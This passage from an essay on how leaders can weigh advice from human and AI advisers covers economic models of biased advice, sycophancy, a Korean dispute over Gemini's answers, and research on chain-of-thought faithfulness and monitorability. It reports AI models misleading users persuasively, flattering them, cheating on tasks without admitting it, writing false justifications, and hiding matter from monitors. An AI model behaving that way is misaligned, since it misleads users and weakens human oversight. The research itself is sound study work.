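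When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and the number of false ones did not improve the prediction. The false claims are more likely a side effect of having to produce many facts, because the model runs out of good ones. Either way, a speaker with 25 facts, ten of them false, looks better informed to a non-expert than one with eight true facts. It is therefore worth having an opponent with time to look things up, who could expose the ten false ones.

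People are also poor at resisting an AI adviser that argues for a wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a partner in a chat window tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

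| Persuader | Followed when it argued for the right answer | Followed when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |
| Paid human | 85% | 35% |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was three times as large when it was misleading people as when it was helping them. Most people already followed good advice from a human, so a more persuasive adviser could increase that number only slightly, but it could get many more people to follow bad advice. On these figures, a quiz taker does better with Claude than with the human only if the persuader argues for the right answer at least three-quarters of the time. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, while the humans' did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites more recent work in which AI models also outdid professional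 political consultants.

### Whether stronger advisers are easier to judge

A stronger adviser's mistakes are harder to catch because they are subtler and its explanations are more convincing. Khan's finding about stronger consultants shows what happens when the judge hears only the adviser. But a stronger critic is also better at finding mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. They also cite a 2025 study of four kinds of contest in which debate did best, although every method worked less well as the stronger system's lead grew. When both debaters improve, the effects don't cancel out, because the judge stays the same. Kenton's judges sometimes did worse with debate than without it when they were much weaker than the debaters.

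Non-experts also have less to gain from judging the arguments when the adviser is more accurate. In Recchia's first study, participants rejected about 38 per cent of the model's wrong answers and 18 per cent of its right ones. Rejecting wrong answers about twice as often as right ones improves accuracy only if the adviser is right less than about two-thirds of the time. If the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, participants would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to improve accuracy, and very few non-experts will manage that by listening to arguments.

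This is a case against listening only if every mistake is equally serious. Participants in that study avoided 72 of the model's errors but made about 100 new ones. If acting on a wrong recommendation does at least one and a half times as much harm as turning down a right one, they were better off overall. A health minister deciding whether to withdraw a vaccine, or a prime minister deciding whether to commit 10,000 bombers, may well face a much bigger difference in harm. For such decisions, a critic who can point to something the minister can check is worth having even when the adviser is nearly always right.

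## Advisers with aims of their own

Often the only people who can answer a principal's question also have a stake in the answer. Lindemann believed in bombing, Blackett worked for the Navy, and both knew far more than Churchill about what a given number of aircraft could do. Such an adviser may be honest and want almost the same thing as the principal, but with a little more of it for his own side.

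Economists call advice *cheap talk* when the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the principal cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a principal can learn from such advice.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Suppose Churchill had to choose what share of Britain's new aircraft should go to Bomber Command, with the rest going to Coastal Command. Let θ be the share that would best serve his aims. Every value of θ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to him. An adviser knows θ but wants the share to be θ + 0.1. If Churchill chooses the share a, his loss is (a − θ)² and the adviser's is (a − θ − 0.1)².

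Churchill can't learn θ just by asking, because an adviser who expects a correction will cancel it out. If Churchill believes whatever he hears, the adviser will say 0.6 when θ is 0.5. If he subtracts 0.1 to correct for this, the adviser will say 0.7, and if he subtracts 0.2, the adviser will say 0.8.

But the adviser can credibly say whether θ is "low" or "high" if "low" means below 0.3. Churchill then chooses the middle of the range he has heard, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who knows that θ is exactly 0.3 wants a share of 0.4. That is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so he doesn't care which word he uses. He tells the truth in all other cases because he prefers the result of saying "low" if θ is any lower and the result of saying "high" if it is any higher.

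The boundary between "low" and "high" has to be off-centre. If it were at 0.5, Churchill would choose 0.25 on hearing "low" and 0.75 on hearing "high". An adviser who knew that θ was 0.45 would want him to choose 0.55. Since 0.75 is closer to that than 0.25, the adviser would say "high", and Churchill could no longer trust that "high" meant above 0.5.

Three ranges are impossible with this adviser. For him to be honest at every boundary, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times his bias, or 0.4. Even if the first range had almost no length, the other two would need more than 0.4 and 0.8, which is more than the whole scale. In general, an adviser with bias b can credibly distinguish N ranges only if

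2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At most five ranges are possible with a bias of 0.02, three with 0.05, and one with 0.25 or more, in which case the advice carries no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that under much more general assumptions the adviser still in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found and repaired errors in the proof, and the theorem is correct. Even when informative advice is possible, the two sides can get stuck with the principal ignoring all advice and the adviser therefore having no reason to say anything useful.

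### When handing over the decision beats listening

If Churchill ignores this adviser and chooses 0.5, his expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If he listens and then decides for himself, each range adds the cube of its length divided by 12, so his expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. If he lets the adviser decide, the share is always 0.1 too high and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010. Delegating to an adviser he knows is biased therefore cuts his expected loss to about a third of what it would be if he took the advice and decided himself.

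Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a principal can do better by delegating a decision than by listening to advice and then deciding, provided the adviser's bias is small. Delegating introduces a small, constant bias but makes use of everything the adviser knows, whereas a principal who keeps the decision gives the adviser a reason to distort the advice and so loses detail. The table gives the expected loss for several biases in the aircraft example. In the last column, the adviser decides but may not go above a limit, which is best set at 1 minus the bias.

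| Adviser's bias | Ignoring | Listening | Delegating | Delegating with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The ranking reverses at a bias of about 0.289, where b² equals 1/12. Above that, Churchill should decide alone rather than delegate freely. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the adviser's advice is worthless, but Churchill should still let him decide. Limiting the adviser's choices helps most when the bias is large. With a bias of 0.3, it is still worth delegating to an adviser who may send at most 70 per cent of the aircraft to Bomber Command. In this example, some limit is worth using for any bias below 0.5.

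All this assumes that the principal knows how biased the adviser is. Suppose Churchill thinks the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.4. Delegating then gives a loss of 0.16, almost twice the loss from ignoring the adviser. Listening gives a loss of about 0.106, because the adviser always says "high" and Churchill always chooses 0.65. Delegation is therefore the best choice when the principal has the adviser's aims roughly right, but the worst when the principal has badly misjudged them. A prime minister probably understands the aims of a friend of twenty years better than those of an AI system released last month.

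An AI system's recommendations may not reveal its aims either. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model a system that ranks the options but may misread which ones the user has in mind. They show that its recommendations can all match the user's preferences even though its own ranking differs. In their example with three options, the recommendations reveal that the system prefers the first to the second, but the third could be anywhere in its ranking. The difference would become visible only when the system stopped misreading which options the user had in mind.

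### Adding a second adviser

Churchill had more than one adviser, but a second adviser does not always correct for the first one's bias. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a model in which two advisers both know θ and speak one after the other. They proved that the principal gains nothing by consulting both advisers if they lean the same way. Suppose θ is 0.5, the first adviser wants the principal to choose 0.6, and the second wants 0.7. If the first says θ is 0.6, the second could expose the exaggeration but won't, because he prefers 0.6 to 0.5.

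Asking the two separately can help. If Churchill commits to using the lower of their two figures, neither adviser can raise the figure he uses by exaggerating alone, and neither wants to lower it, so both may as well tell the truth. But this works only if both advisers know θ exactly, since the lower of two honest but imprecise estimates will usually be too low. It also fails if they agree on a figure beforehand.

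Advisers who lean in opposite directions are much more useful, even when the second hears the first. Suppose θ is 0.5 again, but the first adviser wants 0.6 and the second wants 0.4. Churchill accepts the first adviser's figure unless the second names one that is more than 0.2 lower. If the first adviser says 0.6, the second can answer with a figure just under 0.4, and Churchill has good reason to believe it. If 0.6 were correct, the second adviser would want 0.5 and would prefer 0.6 to anything below 0.4. Exaggerating therefore gets the first adviser a share just under 0.4, so he does better by saying 0.5. The second adviser then gains nothing by objecting, because he would have to name a figure below 0.3, which is further from the 0.4 he wants than 0.5 is.

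The rule fails near the bottom of the scale. If θ is 0.05, the first adviser can safely say 0.15, because the second would have to reply with a negative share. Krishna and Morgan proved that the principal cannot learn everything if each adviser speaks only once, but that hearing both is better than hearing one. Further rounds of rebuttal can reveal the rest. To use a rule like this in 1942, Churchill would have had to know roughly how far Lindemann and Tizard each leaned. But if he had known only which way each leaned, he would still have had good reason to trust a figure they both accepted.

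When a decision has several parts, the principal can choose what to ask each adviser about. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, credit Marco Battaglini with showing in 2002 that biased advisers can then reveal everything, if they are perfectly informed. Suppose a minister must set spending on roads and on railways. One adviser wants £10 million more for roads than she would but agrees with her about railways. The other wants £10 million more for railways but agrees with her about roads. The minister should ask the roads adviser about railways and the railways adviser about roads. Neither can gain by lying, because each controls only the figure on which they agree with her. An adviser who wants more of everything can still give useful advice on how to divide a fixed total.

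However, a roads lobbyist probably knows less about railways than the railways lobbyist does. The two could also agree that each will overstate the funding needed for the other's favourite by £5 million. Each would then get half of the extra £10 million they want for their own favourite, but the other's favourite would get £5 million too much. If an adviser's loss is the sum of the squared differences, in millions of pounds, between the spending they want and the spending that results, the deal reduces each adviser's loss from 10², or 100, to 5² + 5², or 50. The minister would overspend by £5 million on roads and £5 million on railways.

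### Loyal advisers and well-informed ones

Leaders often have to choose between a loyal adviser and a better-informed one. Migrow and colleagues studied this choice for advisers with imperfect information. In effect, the leader wants to match a policy to the share of voters who support it, and she and the advisers have each asked one randomly chosen voter. The loyal adviser sometimes gets the voter's answer wrong, while the better-informed adviser never does but wants a policy further from the leader's own.

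Suppose the loyal adviser is right about his voter 80 per cent of the time and has a bias of only 0.04, and that consulting people costs almost nothing. The best choice then depends on the bias of the better-informed adviser:

| Bias of the better-informed adviser | Best choice | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.117 | Consult both | 0.039 |
| 0.117 to 0.125 | Consult only the better-informed adviser | 0.042 |
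| Above 0.125 | Consult only the loyal adviser | 0.051 |

Her loss from deciding alone would be 0.056. In the middle row, she does better without the loyal adviser, even though that adviser is honest. If she consults only the better-informed adviser, a lie about what his voter said would move her decision by 0.25. Because his bias is 0.12, the lie would put the decision 0.13 past the policy he wants, while the truth leaves it 0.12 short, so he tells the truth. If she also consults the loyal adviser, each report has less influence on her decision. A lie then moves it by as little as 0.22, which leaves it closer to the policy he wants than the truth would, so lying benefits him.

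The example shows that an extra honest opinion can hurt, although the middle range is narrow here and no real leader could measure a bias so finely. Migrow and colleagues also use the model to explain why new leaders with very different politics dismiss experienced officials, even competent ones. If a leader doesn't know how biased the better-informed adviser is, learning that he is probably more sympathetic than she feared can make it worth consulting the loyal adviser again.

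### Competition between AI systems

AI advisers come from companies with interests of their own, and a user can consult several at once. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition among advisers can make up for the lack of one that shares the user's goals. In their example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system aims to help the patient but also favors its sponsor's drug. The average of the systems' goals may match the doctor's even though no single system's goals do.

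Suppose there are three companies, and each system scores a prescription by the benefit to the patient plus a bonus of 0.3 if the drug is its sponsor's. Averaged over the three systems, every drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

In general, let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to the i-th AI system or its developer. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to at most 1, and a constant c such that

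|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. In the drug example, the weights are a third each, c is −0.1 and ε is zero. If there is also a cheap generic drug that no sponsor sells, the average is biased against it by 0.1. Setting c to −0.05 splits the difference and leaves an ε of 0.05.

Each developer commits to a way of conversing with users, as it does when it releases a model, and each chooses the best one for itself given what the others have done. Collina and colleagues prove three results about the outcome:

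- If an adviser with exactly the user's goals could have led the user to the best action, the user does about as well with the competing systems.
- The user doesn't have to be a strategist. It is enough to report honestly, in each round, how good each action now looks, and then to choose among the actions with a tendency towards the better ones. This result requires that a perfectly aligned adviser could have taught the user roughly what each action was worth.
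- If the user tries out all the systems and then relies only on the best one, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, whatever the distribution of the facts.

To see why the third result holds, suppose every system on offer serves the doctor worse than an aligned one would. Switching to the aligned outcome would raise the doctor's score, and therefore the weighted average of the companies' scores, so at least one company would gain. That company could offer the aligned adviser itself, and the doctor would choose it. The situation can therefore be stable only if the doctor is already within 2ε (0.1 in the generic drug case) of the best result.

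Collina and colleagues also tested how easily the condition holds. They gave a language model instructions for judging 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its judgements as the user's, then made up to 100 imperfect copies by rewording the instructions. They did something similar with film ratings, and used real survey answers for a third test. In all three, the best mixture of AI systems matched the user much more closely than the best single system. A mixture can't do worse than the best single system, because it may put all its weight on that system, so the finding is the size of the improvement. The rewording test also makes the condition easier to meet, because the errors scatter around the user's own view. The survey data are better evidence for the real market. In simulations of the game where the user picks one system, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and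 sometimes much better.

The condition fails if all the systems' goals are biased in the same direction. If every developer gains when patients take more drugs, any average of the systems' goals will also favour more drugs, and adding another system with the same bias won't help. This problem differs from shared errors because the systems may be able to work out the right answer.

Collusion breaks a different step of the argument. A company that could win the doctor over with a better adviser might hold back because its rivals have promised to hold back too. When the condition holds exactly, no deal can harm the doctor and benefit every company that counts in the average, so the companies would need threats or payments among themselves to sustain such a deal. But if they share an interest, as the two transport advisers did in wanting more spending, they can all gain at the user's expense.

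However, the third result depends on the user working out how good each system's advice is before choosing one, which is the hardest requirement for a non-expert to meet. A doctor might do this by following up patients. But a minister who can't tell good advice from bad will choose the system that seems best, and developers will then compete to make their systems look good.

### Human advisers who expect a second opinion from AI

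A human adviser may also change what they say if they suspect the client will ask ChatGPT afterwards. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what the AI system will say, for instance by asking it, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it. In the model, the adviser steers the client best by shifting the advice away from the AI's answer.

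Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge will cost £20 million and knows that the chatbot's estimate will be £30 million. The minister has no opinion and will average the figures she receives. If the engineer is certain that she will ask the chatbot, he should say £10 million, which brings the average to £20 million. If there is an even chance that she will ask it, his best figure is £18 million. The minister then ends up with £24 million if she asks the chatbot and £18 million if she doesn't, and neither matches the engineer's estimate.

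The more likely the client is to consult the AI system, the more the adviser should shade. Advisers shade most when the client's trust in the system is moderate, because if she trusts it very little there is nothing to offset, and if she trusts it completely, trying to offset it is pointless. The adviser's remaining error disappears when the client always or never consults the system, because a single figure can then be exactly right.

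This theory describes what advisers should do, but Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment measured how clients respond to advice, not whether advisers follow the theory. In an online game, 69 people made forecasts about running a city, saw recommendations labelled as coming from AI systems or a human expert, and forecast again. When they saw advice from two AI systems, they gave some weight to each and about a third to their own first forecast. A crude version of shading reduced their average error compared with unadjusted advice. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some people didn't try to get it and others tried but failed.

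A minister with honest advisers should therefore tell them whether she will consult an AI system, or ask for their estimate in writing and tell them she will judge it by itself. An £18 million estimate is useful for offsetting a chatbot's advice, but a colleague who later finds it in the file will take it for the engineer's opinion. If an adviser is trying to steer her toward a decision she doesn't want, he will do so less accurately if he doesn't know whether she will consult an AI system.

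### Systems that lean towards the user's own view

The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model is always biased in the same direction. *Sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear, instead biases advice towards whatever the principal already thinks. A minister who favours a tax cut and one who opposes it can both consult the same system and feel vindicated. Asking a second or third system may not help, because they may all favour the minister's existing view.

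Suppose a system's own judgement is right 90 per cent of the time, but when it disagrees with the user it gives in 30 per cent of the time. It then endorses the user's view 93 per cent of the time when that view is right (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 37 per cent of the time when it is wrong (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3). Its agreement therefore favours the view by only 2.5 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for a system that never gives in. Its disagreement still counts 9 to 1 against the view, because it gives in equally often whether its own judgement was right or wrong. So the user should give more weight to such a system's disagreement than to its agreement. If the system can't guess the user's view, its agreement also favours the view by 9 to 1.

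Developers can make a system sycophantic without meaning to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT far too agreeable, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. According to El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón*, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the mechanisms that limited flattery. Early test results looked good because testers tended to prefer the new version, and none of the tests measured sycophancy. The next month a Canadian recruiter, Allan Brooks, spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery with consequences for world security. He began to doubt it when he took it to Google's Gemini. A second system can evidently help when it hasn't been part of the conversation.

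Later studies measured the problem more widely. El Día's *Algunas inteligencias artificiales cometen errores para satisfacer al usuario* describes research published in Science in 2026, in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deceit or harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, very agreeable systems could make people more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair a quarrel. A study in Nature found that training five models to be warmer could raise their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Another, published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, found that models agreed more with an opinion when users stated it as their own ("I believe this is so") than when they attributed it to somebody else, while users' claims to be experts made less difference. A leader can use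 the finding about attribution by presenting a plan to the model as a stranger's.

However, a test covering a much broader set of decisions is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The AI system was sycophantic, in that it flattered people and offered more considerations on the side they already leaned towards. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, which the vast majority of the experts surveyed had not expected. Making the system more sycophantic weakened this shift, but its information apparently outweighed its flattery. Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic versions, and leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

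These results are compatible. Someone who has just had a quarrel is asking for a verdict on their own behaviour and may hear little they didn't already know, while someone choosing between investments is more likely to learn something. A political leader may be in either position. Schwardmann's participants had initial leanings, but they had not announced them to the country or asked a party to defend them, as a leader may have. Moving away from a first opinion also doesn't necessarily bring someone closer to the truth.

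### President Lee and his opponents ask Gemini

In October 2026, South Korean politicians showed how easily both sides of an argument can get support from one AI system. A new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency opened on 2 October, and its head, Kim Ji-yong, attended President Lee Jae Myung's Cabinet meeting on 20 October. The heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from these meetings. The opposition objected that the agency should keep its distance because it might have to investigate the president or his ministers.

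The next day Lee posted an answer from Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to Segye Ilbo's *李 “제미나이에 물어보니 위헌적 억지”… 중수청장·공소청장 국무회의 배석 불가론 반박*, the answer was that the objection was unconstitutional obstinacy and sophistry, because the law puts the agency under the president's authority and keeping its head out of the Cabinet would deny the president's power to supervise the administration.

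Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that Kim Jae-won, a leading member of the People Power Party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality, and Gemini warned that it could. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Gemini warned a third, Na Kyung-won, that using the president's supervisory power to justify attendance could threaten the agencies' neutrality. The Korea Times also reported that she accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted.

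Gemini's answers to Lee and Kim Jae-won could both be accurate, since Lee's was about his powers and Kim's was about public confidence. The law may well allow the president to invite the agency's head, and the invitation may also make people doubt the agency's independence. The choice of question largely determined which side the answer would support. That choice is political, and Gemini has no special authority on it. The word "sophistry" sounds more like an advocate than a legal reference work, which fits Na's accusation but doesn't prove it.

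Lee's office replied that he had used Gemini to check facts about the law, not to ask how to govern. Lee himself gave a different explanation. In OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기*, he said he had quoted Gemini not because he didn't know the answer, but so that his critics would feel how elementary their mistake was. If so, he wasn't taking advice, because he had already decided and was quoting the answer for other people's benefit. He has also consulted AI systems in earnest. Before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. The agency's head attended Cabinet again on 27 October.

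An answer that somebody has chosen to publish is weak evidence, even if the system is good. Suppose Gemini's answers support a correct position 90 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 40 per cent of the time, so that a single endorsement is 2.25 times as likely when the position is correct. If the answers are independent, a politician who can try three wordings and publish any favourable answer will get one 99.9 per cent of the time when right and 78 per cent of the time when wrong. A published endorsement is then less than 1.3 times as likely when the position is correct. A leader who rewords a question in private until the answer sounds sensible has the same problem and may not notice it.

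The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor* that this private use of AI may give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". An essay summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* similarly argues that users' questions reflect what they already believe, so the answers do too. It cites the night in May 2011 when Barack Obama's advisers looked at much the same intelligence and disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in the house at Abbottabad. An AI system might have merged their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent, which would have looked more precise but hidden what they disagreed about.

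Schwardmann's experiment counts against the strongest form of this worry, since an AI adviser that only returned people's assumptions could not have moved them from their first opinions. But Lee's post shows the kind of user Yarhi-Milo has in mind, one with a position to defend and the freedom to choose the question. A leader can guard against this with little effort by having an opponent, or an aide playing one, also write the question, and then comparing the two answers. If the answers agree, the wording probably didn't produce the result.

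The essay's remedy is to design AI for national security as a "benevolent antagonist", which looks for the strongest competing explanation and separates facts from inferences. This replaces a bias towards the leader with a bias against the leader, which is better in one way because the leader at least knows the direction of the bias. But a system instructed to object will object to good plans as well as bad ones, so the leader learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects. The leader can learn more by asking for the best case against the plan and, in a fresh conversation, the best case against the alternative, and then having someone check the most specific claim in each.

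## Whether an adviser's stated reasons can be relied on

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the advice. A leader who asks an adviser why a plan is bad may be reassured by a clear explanation that is not faithful. Even a clear and faithful explanation may not help the leader spot errors in the advice.

Lindemann's paper of 1942 was clear, but he told Tizard that the effects would be catastrophic even if its numbers fell short, so the arithmetic was probably not what had convinced him. The paper helped Tizard find errors, but not Churchill. Other explanations combine these qualities differently:

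| Explanation | Can a layperson follow it? | Does it report what produced the advice? | Does it help anyone find errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann's arithmetic | Yes | Probably not | Yes, a specialist |
| Every number a language model computes on the way to an answer | No | Yes | Hardly |
| A 17-million-line Lean proof | No | Not necessarily | Yes, anyone with a proof checker |
| "I chose this drug because you aren't pregnant", said by a doctor to a woman who is | Yes | Yes | Yes, the patient |

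Explanations can improve people's decisions even when people find them harder to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with the help of an AI system. Some saw which features of the applicant had most influenced the system's prediction, and this did not make them more accurate. Others saw a *counterfactual* explanation, which describes what would have to change for the system to make a different prediction. Participants rated these explanations as less understandable than the other kinds, but made more accurate decisions with them.

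People also like explanations that fit what they already believe. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants judging loan decisions favoured explanations based on income or employment, and a few dismissed age, gender and marriage as irrelevant to the system's decision. If the system had relied on gender, those few participants would have dismissed the explanation that revealed the problem.

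### How well people know their own reasons

Human experts misreport their reasons too. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and offer a plausible theory about them instead. An economist who cites three studies against a tax cut may sincerely believe that the studies convinced her, when the real cause was a teacher's opinion 20 years ago.

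A decision-maker still has some protection against a human adviser's bad reasons. A lawyer can question an expert witness for hours, and the witness has to stay consistent with earlier answers and anything they have published. The decision-maker and the expert also share most of their concepts. When an engineer calls a bridge unsafe, a minister knows roughly what that means. A language model, however, may sort bridges by some feature that no human language has a word for.

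Experts also risk their reputations. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a semester's courses with a simulated human adviser. Some saw the adviser overlook an invalid course, but the adviser or an AI assistant always corrected the mistake, so everyone ended up with a valid schedule. People who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less, though seeing the AI assistant correct it did not make them trust the assistant more. The risk of losing trust this way encourages human advisers to be careful, but also to hide doubts and false starts that the people they advise would want to see.

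Questioning an AI adviser is easy but may reveal little. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it, and all of them tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning either.

However, a principal can change one fact and ask an AI adviser again. This would hardly work with a human adviser, who would remember the first question and try to be consistent. Suppose a system advises against a new port because of the cost of dredging. The minister can open a fresh conversation, describe the same port with half the dredging cost, and see whether the advice changes. This tests the adviser itself, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of strangers.

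A minister who tests an AI adviser's stated reason by asking the question with and without it should ask each version several times, because answers vary by chance. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can also differ when the model and the data are the same. If the advice doesn't change when the stated reason is removed, that doesn't prove the reason was false. Suppose the dredging cost and the damage to a nearby wetland were each enough to rule out a port. Removing either one would leave the advice the same, so the minister would have to remove both to see whether they mattered.

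### What chains of thought leave out

Before they answer, many language models write a *chain of thought*, a text that works through the problem. Researchers have tested whether these texts are faithful in much the same way, by changing one thing. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

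An admission is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has relied on something it shouldn't have, such as the principal's known opinion. If the model admits such influences 25 per cent of the time and never admits one falsely, its silence should lower the principal's estimate only to 43 per cent. If it admits them 39 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to 38 per cent.

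These figures may make the models look less faithful than they were. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were classified as faithful by other measures. An economist may likewise get an idea from a colleague's remark, work out a proper argument for it, and then give only the argument. Omitting the remark is defensible if the principal wants to know whether the argument is sound, but less so if the principal wants to know whose remark prompted it.

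Both models are now old, but newer results are also mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and final outputs. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, reading the reasoning made detection worse. GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. If one record in ten contained a violation and the checker never flagged an innocent one, about 2 per cent of the records it passed would contain a violation when it saw only the actions, and about 5 per cent when it also saw the chain of thought.

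OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records behind this comparison or explain why the checker got worse, so we can't conclude that reading the reasoning usually makes a checker worse. The reasoning may have included innocent-sounding explanations for actions the checker would otherwise have questioned. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

A minister usually sees less than these checkers did. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models showed users only summaries of their reasoning in May 2026, and some of Anthropic's newest models omitted the reasoning unless the customer asked for it. A summary can misrepresent the chain of thought, which can itself misrepresent how the model produced the answer.

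### Answers that need no written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) argued that being able to read models' reasoning was a valuable opportunity for AI safety but might be fragile. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing down intermediate steps, just as a person who can't multiply 83 by 97 in their head has to work it out on paper. This is one reason to expect the written steps to reflect, to some extent, how the model reached its answer. The argument gets weaker as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything.

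AI models have quickly become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of questions without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every year. AISI's more recent tests used mathematics problems and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six. The two sets of tests are too different to combine, but at one doubling a year, going from six minutes to 40 would take nearly three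 years.

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues investigated what affects how easily a model can be monitored through its written reasoning, or chain of thought, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Later training, which rewards models for good answers or uses text written by other models, can make them better at controlling what goes into their chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

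AISI also asked models to leave specific things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

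A principal can no longer assume that a model needed its written steps to reach an answer, and therefore used them. That assumption is least safe for the short, simple questions a busy leader is likely to ask, because a capable model may need no written steps to answer them. But none of this shows that models usually misreport their reasoning. A grandmaster may see the right move at once and still explain it correctly afterwards.

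### Translating what happens inside a model

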